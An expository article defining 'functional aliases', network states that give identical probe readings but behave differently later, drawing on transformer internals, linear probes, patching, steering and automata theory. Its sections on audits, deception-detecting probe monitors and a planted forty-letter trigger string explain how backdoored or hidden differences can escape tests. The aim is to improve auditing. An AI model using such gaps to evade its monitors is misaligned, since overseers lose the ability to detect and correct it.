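# Functional aliases: neural network states that pass the same probes but behave differently

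## Network states, probes and interventions

A neural network computes with large arrays of numbers, and its *state* at a given moment consists of the numbers on which its later behaviour depends. People who study or check a network rarely look at all of these numbers. They use *probes*, which are measurements that each return a value called a *reading*. Two states are *functional aliases* if every probe in a stated set gives the same reading for both, but the network behaves differently when it continues from each state under the same *future*, for at least one future. A future is whatever happens to the state after the readings, either more input or a deliberate change to the network's internals. "Functional alias" is a working label, not an established term. It applies only relative to a particular set of probes, since one more probe may be enough to tell the two states apart.

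Coin tossing gives a small example, which comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases of a coin, and who has counted k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose a network estimates the probability of heads by calculating exactly (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), and the only probe reads that estimate. The probe reads 2/4, or 0.5, after one head in two tosses, and 21/42, also 0.5, after twenty heads in forty tosses. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.6, after the short record and to 22/43, about 0.51, after the long one. If the next eight tosses were all heads, the estimates would be 0.83 and 0.58. They differ because the network's state also includes the number of tosses, which the probe does not measure.

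### The forward pass and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A typical transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation, from input to output, is a *forward pass*, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the network represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and applies a series of layers that map the current vectors to new ones. Self-attention is the only operation in a layer that lets the vector at one position depend on the vectors at others.

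Self-attention derives three further vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The second part of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the whole layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

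h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. Each part of the layer adds its output to a running sum, called the *residual stream*, instead of overwriting what it receives. After any layer, this sum equals the initial token vectors plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. At the end, a matrix turns the last position's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

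The program keeps the keys and values of the text so far in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) defines each layer's cache as the keys and values of all its attention heads (the parallel units into which attention divides) at every position so far. When a new token arrives, the model computes a query, key and value for that token alone and attends to the stored keys and values.

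### Activation states and weight states

A network's "state" can mean its weights or its activations. The *weight state* consists of the trained weights, the numbers in the matrices that the layers apply. The *activation state* consists of the activations that later computation can use. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), the learned weights implement an algorithm that transforms activations step by step into an output. The activation state changes with every token, while the weights change only when someone trains or edits the model.

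The two coin records produce a pair of activation states. The weights are the same, and only the preceding text differs. A pair of weight states would be two versions of a model, such as those before and after extra training, that give identical answers to every question in a test but different answers to at least one question outside it.

With transformers it is easy to underestimate how much the activation state contains. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats text generation as a process with a memory. In slightly altered notation, each step has the form

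(C(t), o(t)) = f(C(t−1), x(t)),

where x(t) is the new token, C(t) is the KV cache over all tokens so far and at all layers, and o(t) is the final-layer residual stream at the current position. The vector o(t) determines the probabilities for the next token. The cache is what the model carries forward. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the cached keys and values are themselves functions of the residual stream, so one can also describe the full state as the residual stream at every layer and every position. On either description, the last position is only a small part of it.

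A model with 32 layers that has processed 1,000 tokens has computed 32,000 residual-stream vectors, one per layer and position. A typical probe reads one of them, often the one at the last position, because the next prediction comes from there. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so when later tokens arrive, no attention head reads the top layer's output at an earlier position. A probe at the top layer therefore measures something very close to the current answer, but it reads a vector that later attention won't read directly, though lower layers may hold the same information.

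Some current models store information about earlier tokens as keys and values in only some of their layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models that Li and colleagues study, three of every four layers replace attention over earlier positions with a recurrent state, a running summary that the layer updates with each token. The activation state of such a model includes these summaries as well as the keys and values in the remaining layers.

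### How a linear probe works

The commonest probe on activations is linear. Let h be the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and position. The probe computes a single score,

s = w·h + b,

where w is a list of learned numbers as long as h, and b is one further learned number. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no property the usual method is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs for which the right label is known, saves the activations, and lets a standard algorithm find the w and b whose predictions come closest to the labels. The model's own weights do not change. Geometrically, w picks out one direction in the space of activations, and two activations that differ only at right angles to it get the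 same score.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses probes of this kind in a small game. The prompt sets an "access flag" to 0 or 1, and a speaker who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. A truth probe is trained to predict the flag's true value, whoever is asking. Jayabahu fits a separate logistic regression at each layer to the residual stream at the final position of the prompt, where the model's next-token probabilities are its answer.

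Of the game's 1,000 rounds, 700 go into the training set and 300 are held out. The vector w may contain thousands of numbers, enough to fit accidental features of a few hundred examples. Scoring the probe on the held-out rounds guards against this. However, Jayabahu points out that a random split can leave the same prompt configurations on both sides, so a good held-out score does not establish that the probe would work on prompts from an independent template.

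The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two positive examples score 2.1 and 0.4, and two negative examples score 0.9 and −1.3. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order (only 0.4 against 0.9 is wrong), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the examples backwards. Reversing the sign of every score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so a value near zero is a strong signal, unlike a value near 0.5. A probe with an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set can still make errors on new examples.

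AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b doesn't affect it, because b adds the same constant to every score. Acting on a probe still requires choosing a threshold, which sets the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

### Behavioural tests, patching and steering

A behavioural test needs no access to the inside of the model. The tester runs the model on a finite set of inputs and records the outputs or compares them with reference answers. Examples include benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Barez and colleagues describe such tests as fast and say they take little compute, since they require only forward passes and a comparison of answers. A test question with a fixed scoring rule is also a probe in the broad sense of a fixed measurement. It is often the most natural probe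 for comparing two weight states, because the tester can put the same question to both models and check whether the answers match.

An *intervention* changes the network's state, unlike a probe or a behavioural test. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes this distinction for linear directions, which researchers use to measure states with probes and to change them by steering.

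Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during a run with saved ones from a run on a different input, and then observing the effect on the output. Take a prompt that asks for the city of the Eiffel Tower. The researcher runs it and saves the activations. A second prompt, with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, yields the answer "Rome". The researcher runs this second prompt again, replaces the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer flips from "Rome" to "Paris", the example that *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses, the component in question has a causal role in producing it. Often the answer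 moves only part of the way. With M as the margin by which the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", one can express the effect as a fraction:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(Colosseum)) / (M(Eiffel Tower) − M(Colosseum)).

A value near 1 means that the patch restores nearly all of the difference, and a value near 0 means that it has little effect. Values below 0 or above 1 also occur. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call it a standard technique with many variants and little consensus on how to choose among them.

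Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv.

The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α its strength. Researchers often compute v as a difference of averages. For refusal, they average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, do the same for matched prompts with which it complies, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the result should make refusal more likely, and subtracting it should make refusal less likely. The weights stay the same. How long the push lasts also matters. Li and colleagues distinguish a one-shot write, which changes the activations once at a few positions, from a persistent one, which keeps the vector in place at every position. A linear probe at the steered layer and position will shift by exactly α(w·v). Researchers can calculate this shift beforehand, but they have to run the model to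 learn what happens to the output.

Researchers can also combine a probe with a patch, a procedure that Barez and colleagues set out step by step. One input has the property that the probe detects and a second lacks it. The researcher runs both, takes from the first activation, h₁, only the part that lies along the probe's direction, and puts it in place of the corresponding part of the second, h₂. With a single direction w, the patched activation is

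h₂ + [w·(h₁ − h₂) / (w·w)] w.

The probe now gives this activation the same score as h₁, while the components orthogonal to w still come from the second input. If the output for the second input shifts towards the property, the model uses information in the patched component. If the output does not shift, h₁ and the patched activation have the same probe score but produce different outputs.

### Audits and monitors

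An *audit* checks a model before release, and a *monitor* checks a model in use. Sharkey and colleagues name both among the practical goals of research on model internals. An auditor can choose the inputs, repeat a run and compare versions of the model. If the developer gives access only to outputs, the auditor is limited to behavioural tests. With access to activations, the auditor can also train probes, and with permission to change activations, the auditor can patch and steer. A *static audit* observes outputs and activations but changes nothing inside the model.

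A monitor runs alongside real conversations and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. It has to use little compute because it runs all the time. A linear probe suits this because it needs only one dot product with a vector the model has already computed. Jayabahu notes that researchers have proposed truth probes as monitors for deception, and lists among their advantages that they use little compute and leave the model unchanged.

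Auditing and monitoring both use present measurements to predict how a model will behave later. An auditor cannot run conversations that users have not yet had, and a monitor is most useful if it raises the alarm before the harmful output. Both therefore depend on the assumption that states with the same readings will behave alike in the respects that matter. This assumption is easier to test during an audit. An auditor of the coin-tossing network could save the state after each record, append eight heads to both and find the difference within minutes. A monitor that reads only the predicted probability would return 0.5 for either record, and the only further tosses available would be those the user supplies.

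## What makes two states functional aliases

The auditor of the coin-tossing network finds that two states give equal readings before the extra tosses but different predictions after them. A definition of functional aliases needs both comparisons, each written as a relation between states.

### Two relations

Let P be a set of probes, and let p(s) be the reading that probe p returns for state s. Two states s and t *match on P* if

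p(s) = p(t) for every probe p in P.

Let U be a set of futures, and let B(s, u) be the network's behaviour when it continues from s under future u. The two states are *behaviourally equivalent on U* if

B(s, u) = B(t, u) for every future u in U.

Two states are functional aliases relative to P and U if they match on P but are not behaviourally equivalent on U. This means they behave differently under at least one future in U. Such a future is called a *separating future*.

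Two states that match on P are proven to be aliases once a single future in U separates them. Proving that they are not aliases requires an argument that covers every future in U, and U is usually far too large to test exhaustively. P is normally a short list of measurements, so an auditor can run all of them.

For activation states, u is usually a piece of text to append, and B(s, u) gives the probabilities of the text that the model may produce next. For weight states, u is a prompt. Both states must get the same u, and what belongs to u depends on what counts as the system. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theory of what an evaluator can certify about an AI system, describes two natural choices. If the system is the bare model, a prompt or the result of a web search is further input. If the system is the whole deployment, including its prompt template, tools and decoding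 procedure, changing any of these produces a different system. An auditor who treats the bare model as the system but gives search results to only one state has used a different u for each state, and so learns little about the states themselves.

### A lock with a three-digit code

Suppose a lock opens when someone enters 4-7-2. One wrong digit jams it permanently. Once open, it stays open. The only probe is a display that shows "closed" or "open". The lock has five states: fresh, one right digit entered, two right digits entered, open, and jammed.

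A fresh lock and a broken one, which has jammed, both display "closed". None of the 10 one-digit inputs or 100 two-digit inputs opens either lock, so the displays agree in all 111 cases, counting the case of no input. They also agree after 999 of the 1,000 three-digit inputs. The exception is 4-7-2, which opens the fresh lock but leaves the broken one closed.

The two locks are behaviourally equivalent if U contains only inputs shorter than three digits, but the same locks are functional aliases if U also contains the three-digit inputs. A tester who tries ten different three-digit codes at random, each on a new copy of the two locks, has a 1% chance of finding the difference.

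Doing the same for all five states gives a series of groupings. Two states are in the same group in a row if their displays agree after every input up to the length stated for that row.

| Longest input | Groups of states with the same displays |
|---|---|
| None | fresh, one right digit, two right digits, jammed / open |
| One digit | fresh, one right digit, jammed / two right digits / open |
| Two digits | fresh, jammed / one right digit / two right digits / open |
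| Three digits | each state on its own |

Each extra digit splits one group, and locks that have been separated are never grouped together again. The fresh and jammed locks stay in the same group longest because the fresh lock needs the most digits to open.

### What another probe can do

Matching on P is an equivalence relation. Every state matches itself, if s matches t then t matches s, and if s matches t and t matches r then s matches r. The relation therefore divides the states into classes, and the two states in an alias pair always belong to the same class.

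Adding a probe q can split classes but never merge them, because two states that match on the longer list of probes must also match on the shorter one. For example, a counter on the lock that shows how many right digits someone has entered, and drops to zero when the lock jams, would separate "one right digit" and "two right digits" from the rest. The fresh and jammed locks would both read zero and remain aliases. A thermometer on the lock would not split any class. A gauge that measured whether the wheels could still turn would distinguish the fresh lock from the jammed one without anyone entering a digit.

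Mahran works out the same mathematics for an evaluator who cannot tell certain inputs apart. Adding a monitor refines the evaluation only if it separates a pair of inputs that no existing monitor separates. The new monitor does not have to be better overall than the existing ones. Two coarse monitors can separate more pairs together than either does alone, because each may separate pairs that the other misses.

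A number computed from existing readings can't distinguish two states that match on those readings. For example, a logistic probe's probability is a function of its score, so adding the probability to a list that already contains the score leaves every class unchanged. Similarly, if an auditor's scoring system uses only a thousand readings, it must return the same verdict for two states that match on all thousand, however elaborate the system is. If one state is safe and the other isn't, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Mahran states the general result as a lemma that anything an observer computes from what it perceives is constant across the cases it perceives as identical.

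Adding futures to U can create alias pairs but never remove them, the reverse of adding probes. A larger U can only split the classes of behaviourally equivalent states, so two equivalent states that match on every probe may become aliases, as the fresh and broken locks did. There are no aliases exactly when every class of matching states fits inside a class of behaviourally equivalent states.

Two states with the same readings will behave the same on all further input if two conditions hold. First, the readings must determine the current behaviour. Second, the readings before an input, together with the input, must determine the readings after it. The two states then still match after one input, and therefore after any number of inputs. The lock's display fails the second condition, since "closed" followed by the digit 2 sometimes gives "open" and sometimes "closed". In the coin example,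 the two counts meet both conditions, but the estimate alone does not.

*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) considers systems in which a fixed set of programs writes values and another set reads them. It proves that two reachable states give the same answers to every allowed continuation if and only if their current reads agree. In one example, each state has three parts (x₁, x₂, h), each 0 or 1, and the system reads only x₁ and x₂. The eight internal states form four behavioural classes, each containing two states that differ only in h and that no allowed continuation can distinguish.

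### Tolerances and missing tests

Two states will seldom give exactly the same probe readings, so a usable definition needs one tolerance, ε, for readings and another, δ, for behaviour. Two states s and t match if |p(s) − p(t)| ≤ ε for every probe p. They are aliases if they match and some future makes their behaviour differ by more than δ. Any claim about aliases should state both tolerances. If ε is large, two states may count as matching even though the probes detected the difference between them.

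Matching readings within a tolerance ε is not transitive, so it does not sort states into separate classes. With ε = 0.05, a reading of 0.50 matches 0.54, and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 does not match 0.58. Rounding the readings to one decimal place restores the classes but puts 0.549 and 0.551 in different ones.

Missing tests cause the same trouble even when every reading is exact. Suppose a tester asks state A only question 1 and state B only question 2, and both answer "yes". State C answers "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. A does not conflict with B, and B does not conflict with C, but A conflicts with C. This problem arises in *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026), which uses a model of five interacting agents where the data do not cover every action from every state. An auditor who has asked different versions of a model different questions may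 likewise observe no conflict between them, but this does not show that they behave the same.

For language models, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, measure how far apart two states are in their futures. They fix a bank of operations, such as querying a relation, inverting it or running a small program, and save the state before choosing an operation, so that the choice cannot influence the state. For each operation k they record the probabilities σₖ(h) that the model gives to its possible responses. The distance between two states h and ĥ is

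FSD(h, ĥ) = average over k of JS(σₖ(h), σₖ(ĥ)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69, in natural units, for distributions with no overlap. Although h stands for the hidden state at one layer and position, the model computes its response from the whole preceding text, so the distance really compares full activation states.

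An average distance can be small even when two states differ completely on the one future that an auditor cares about. In a bank of twenty equally weighted operations, two states that respond identically to nineteen and completely differently to the twentieth have a distance of about 0.035. Two states that differ slightly on every operation could have the same distance. To account for this, Ma and colleagues report the worst task family and the 95th percentile as well as the mean when they use the measure to compare compressed descriptions of a state. The definition of aliases avoids the problem because it depends on whether any single future separates the states.

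The tolerance has to apply to each probe separately, because averaging would also break the rule that new probes never merge classes. If two states' readings differ by 0.08 on one probe, they fail a tolerance of 0.05. Adding a second probe on which the states agree would lower the average difference to 0.04, and the states would then match.

### Where the idea comes from

Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" set out much of this. In it, an experimenter feeds inputs to a sealed machine with finitely many states and watches the outputs. Two states are indistinguishable if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both. Moore also gave a limit on how long the input sequences need to be, which matters for whether a finite test can be enough.

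Moore also noticed that an experiment can change the state it examines. In some machines, some input can distinguish any given pair of states, but no single experiment can establish which state the machine started in. The lock is such a machine. Entering 2 reveals whether the first two correct digits had already been entered, but if they had not, the lock jams and the tester can no longer find out whether it was fresh. With several copies of the lock in the same state, the tester could try 4-7-2 on one, 7-2 on another and 2 on a third. A researcher can easily copy an activation state by saving the cache and continuing from it as often as necessary, which is why Ma and colleagues can apply many operations to one saved state.

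Whether two states behave the same also depends on what the experimenter may observe. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, kept the style of Moore's definition but simplified it. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) describes their machines as black boxes that give only "yes" or "no" outputs. It also discusses a pair of machines from Robin Milner, a computer scientist who studied interacting processes. According to this work, Milner's experimenter cannot tell the two apart because they are designed to reveal only whether a sequence belongs to a language. B(s, u) involves the same choice of what to observe. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 from one state and 0.6 from another behaves identically if the tester records only the most likely word. Li and colleagues count two states as the same belief only if they agree however one reads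 the prediction, both now and after the same new evidence.

The standard version without internal states comes from Nerode's (1958) *Linear automaton transformations*, and it compares input histories instead. Two histories x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the machine gives the same answer after x followed by z as after y followed by z. For the lock, "5" and "9-9-9" are equivalent because no further input opens the lock after either, but "4" and "4-7" are not, because the digit 2 opens the lock only after "4-7". The infinitely many possible histories fall into five classes, one for each state of the lock. This version suits a tester who can't see a model's internals and can only compare what it does after two different prompts.

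Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study processes that generate an endless series of observations, and put two histories in the same *causal state* if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. One can find the causal states by grouping histories first by the probabilities they give for the next observation, then for the next two, and so on, with each step refining the previous grouping. In a process that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever, the next symbol is 0 both after a 1 and after a 1 followed by a 0. A probe that reads only the prediction for the next symbol therefore returns the same value for both histories, even though the next two symbols are 0, 0 after the first history and 0, 1 after the second.

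Most probes of a language model's current answer stop at the first step or before it. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are the smallest set of states that predicts as well as the full history allows, so a coarser grouping must lose some predictive information. The current causal state and the next observation together also determine the next causal state, which is the second of the two conditions above. Their theory differs from the definition of aliases in that the process produces the future by itself, without an experimenter choosing it.

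Littman, Sutton and Singh's *Predictive Representations of State* (2002) adds the choice of actions. It represents a system's state by predictions of the form "if one takes these actions, how likely are these observations?" A small set of such predictions can be enough to calculate all the others. For the lock, three questions identify the state: would entering 4-7-2 leave it open, would 7-2, and would 2? Only the first answer is yes for the fresh lock, only the second after one right digit, and only the third after two. All three answers are no for the jammed lock and yes for the open one.

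The usual alternative is a model with hidden states, which actions change and each observation only partly reveals. Littman and colleagues show that a linear version of their representation never needs more predictions than the smallest such model has hidden states. Any system that a finite model of this kind describes therefore has a probe set without aliases. But the probes have to be predictions about the right futures, and a language model's activations can take so many different values that the bound is of little practical use.

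These works define when two states or histories count as the same. The working label "functional alias" covers a case that none of them focuses on, in which a given set of probes does not meet that standard.

### Similar notions

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, *perceptual aliasing* means that two situations look the same to the program but require different actions. For example, a robot may reach two identical-looking junctions, one of which requires a left turn and the other a right. With functional aliases, the hidden difference is inside the network rather than in the building, and it is the auditor rather than the robot who fails to see it. A robot without memory has a perceptual aliasing problem but no functional aliases, because it is in the same internal state at both junctions and will do the same thing at both. A robot that remembers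 its route is in a different state at each junction, and those states may be functional aliases if the auditor's probe reads only what the camera currently shows.

Kiriukhin (2026), in *Entropy-Rate Selection for Partially Observed Processes*, describes in general terms how random processes can differ in hidden ways. An observation map discards some information, and the *observational fiber* of a visible process is the set of all hidden processes that would produce it. The members of a fiber agree on visible sequences of every length, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. If U contains only ways of observing the visible process, they are behaviourally equivalent. They could become aliases only if U included interventions on the hidden process. Kiriukhin proposes choosing the most random visible process when only some statistics are available, but gives an example in which this choice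 leaves the hidden process ambiguous.

*Model metamers* are different inputs that produce the same activations at some layer of a network, often inputs that a person would never confuse. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are different mixtures of light that look alike. If everything later in the network depends only on that layer, the two inputs must produce the same output, so the resulting states are behaviourally equivalent. Functional aliases match only on what the probes measure, so they can differ in other information that the rest of the network uses. In a transformer, two texts with identical activations at one layer could still lead to different behaviour once the model reads more text, because new tokens also attend to keys and values from lower layers, where the activations can differ.

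Many states differ internally but never behave differently, like the pair that differs only in h. Braun and Saxe (2025) find that in two-layer linear networks, representations can differ while function stays the same. Ma and colleagues test both this case and the case where behavior does differ. In their "semantic collision" condition, two states agree on the current answer but should respond differently to a later operation. In their "lexical anti-collision" condition, the wording varies while the underlying state and all its futures stay the same. A good account of a state should distinguish the pair in the first condition and treat the pair in the second as the same state. An auditor who finds that two sets of activations differ still has to find out whether the difference can affect behavior.

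An ordinary probe error is a false reading, and it can occur with or without aliases. The two locks are aliases even though the display is correct for both, since both are closed. Conversely, a badly trained probe can misread every state and still give different readings to states that behave differently.

*Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a LessWrong post, describes a case that is harder to classify. The post uses probes to check whether a model keeps track of failed attempts before an account locks. The probes confuse "two failures" with "locked", the state after three. To find out whether the model has stored a wrong count or the probe is guessing, the post compares two new probes trained on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a definite but wrong count, both should make the same mistakes. They agree on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong, and the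 post concludes that the model keeps no count and the probe has to guess. If that is right, and nothing else about the model differs between the two cases, the model will treat a locked account and an open one alike. The states are then not functional aliases, even though the correct responses differ, because aliases must differ in what the network actually does. The evidence that the model keeps no count is indirect, however, because two probes of the same kind may both miss information stored in a form they cannot read. If the model acted on that information, the states would be aliases.

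### Inputs that nobody will send

Suppose two versions of a model behave differently only after one particular string of forty random letters. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ such strings, so no ordinary user will ever type that one. The two versions are aliases relative to any test that omits the string if U contains all texts, but they are behaviourally equivalent if U contains only what ordinary users write.

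Neither answer is wrong, but the second depends on an assumption about who uses the model. It is reasonable if the difference is an accident of training and nobody has found the string. It fails if someone planted the difference on purpose, because that person can send the string at the first attempt. The low probability of hitting the string by chance is relevant only for users who type at random. The choice of U should therefore depend on who can reach the model and what they may know, and an auditor who chooses a narrow U should say so. Mahran similarly argues that passing a restricted set of test cases certifies something about those cases only.

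The definition must also restrict the set of interventions, U. If U includes every possible change to the activations, almost any internal difference becomes a behavioural one. In the system with states (x₁, x₂, h), an intervention that swaps h with x₁ makes the next reading depend on h. In a language model, a researcher could copy any activation into the final output calculation. Behavioural equivalence would then mean little more than having identical activations, and nearly all matching states would be aliases. The definition is useful only with a stated list of interventions, chosen because they correspond to something that could happen to the model or because they test a particular hypothesis about it.

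### Differences from sampling noise

A language model usually chooses each token randomly, so two runs from the same state will probably produce different texts. If B(s, u) meant the text from a single run, a state could be an alias of itself.

One remedy is to let B(s, u) be the whole probability distribution over outputs, as Ma and colleagues do. Mahran instead counts the random seed, the number that drives the sampler, as part of the input, so the same state with the same seed always gives the same output. In principle the two conventions can disagree. For example, if one state answers "yes" when the random number is below one half and another answers "yes" when it is above, their probabilities are equal but they give opposite answers for practically every seed. This can't happen with two language model states that share one sampler, because the sampler gives the same text whenever the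 probabilities and the seed are the same.

A tester who sees only sampled answers needs many samples to detect a small difference between two states. Suppose two states each answer "yes" half the time, and the tester takes twenty samples from each. The two counts will typically differ by about three, so a score of ten against thirteen is no evidence that the states differ. The tester needs about 800 samples from each state to detect a real difference of five percentage points around that level at two standard errors. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester could compare one-token answers exactly, using a single forward pass from each state.

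## When two networks count as running different programs

The definition of functional aliases compares readings and behaviour, but not how a network gets from input to output. Two weight states could give the same answer to every possible prompt and still compute it in different ways. They would be behaviourally equivalent as long as U contains only prompts, but many researchers who study network internals would say they run different programs. Whether they do depends on how much detail the word "program" covers.

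### Function, algorithm and implementation

A network that adds hours on a 12-hour clock has three levels of description. The *function* is the pairing of inputs with outputs, here a table of 144 sums. The *algorithm* is a series of steps that produces those outputs, such as adding the two numbers and subtracting 12 if the total is too large. The *implementation* is the weights this particular network uses to carry out the steps. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar division for the study of the brain.

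Many algorithms can usually compute the same function, and each algorithm can usually be implemented in many ways. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the implementation but not the algorithm. Most cases are less clear. Here, a *program* means the procedure a network uses to get from input to output, described at a stated level of detail. Two networks may therefore run the same program at one level and different programs at a finer one.

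The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" gives a well-known example of two algorithms for one function. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing and storing them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could converse as well as a person just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that it would not be intelligent, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

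Nobody could build this machine, because even with only 1,000 sensible sentences at each of 20 turns, it would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, but its size matters when applying the argument to real networks, which have far too few weights to store such a table.

A table is practical for a small task such as addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 59. A table of 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries covers every input, and a short rule gives the same answers. The two respond differently to damage. Changing one entry in the table makes only one sum wrong, while changing the 59 in the rule to 60 makes all 1,711 sums where a + b is 59 or more wrong.

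### One function, many internal representations

Networks with the same layers and the same function can also differ inside. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out how much freedom there is in a network with two layers and no nonlinear step:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and W₂ turns h into the output. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes Qh, but the output stays the same for every input because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

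Suppose W₁ leaves its input unchanged. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have hidden vectors with a dot product of 0. If Q has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1. A researcher who compared hidden vectors by dot product would find the two inputs unrelated in one network and related in the other, even though the networks give identical outputs.

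Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that minimise the training error, and find that the hidden vectors can be arranged in almost any way if nothing else constrains the weights. In a task about items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without losing accuracy. If the weights must also have the smallest possible sum of squares, the training data determine every dot product between hidden vectors, so the vectors can only be rotated or reflected together.

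A probe trained on one network can fail on another, even when both compute the same function. If the weights drift randomly among perfect solutions, a linear decoder trained on the original hidden layer soon becomes inaccurate, although the network's answers never change. Two networks can also have the same hidden vectors but compute different functions, because their output weights differ. Braun and colleagues therefore warn against treating similar representations as evidence of similar function.

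Noise in the weights can separate networks that no input can. A network with a single input and one neuron per layer multiplies x by w₁ and then by w₂. With weights of 1 and 4, or of 2 and 2, it computes 4x. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs both weights, the variance of the output for x = 1 is

(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴,

which is 17σ² + σ⁴ for weights of 1 and 4 but only 8σ² + σ⁴ for weights of 2 and 2. The two weight states agree on every question an auditor could put to them, so they are functional aliases relative to all input-output tests if U includes noise in the weights. Few people would say they run different algorithms, since both multiply twice.

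Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this for their two-layer networks. Only solutions that keep both the hidden vectors and the output weights small minimise the expected error under weight noise, and in those solutions the data determine the dot products between hidden vectors. Neither noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data restricts the solutions in this way.

Their proofs cover only linear networks, but they find the same freedom in a nonlinear network they trained to recognise handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. They also made changes that preserve the output exactly, such as adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. Several of these modified networks lost accuracy faster than the originals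 when noise was added to their weights.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition has become the standard example of networks that learn different algorithms for one function. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention. In the other, attention gave both numbers the same constant weight. Both networks learned the task perfectly, and both learned to represent the numbers as points on circles:

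E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59,

where k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Each network uses several circles with different values of k.

An earlier study by Neel Nanda and others had found an algorithm in the ordinary transformer that resembles reading a clock. The network adds the angles of the two numbers with trigonometric identities such as

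cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

The *Clock* algorithm scores each possible answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, where each hour covers 30°, the sum 8 + 6 becomes 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2. The algorithm has to multiply quantities from one input by quantities from the other. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values.

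Constant attention can only average the two points. According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with constant attention therefore uses a different algorithm, which they call the *Pizza*. The average of E(a) and E(b) is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

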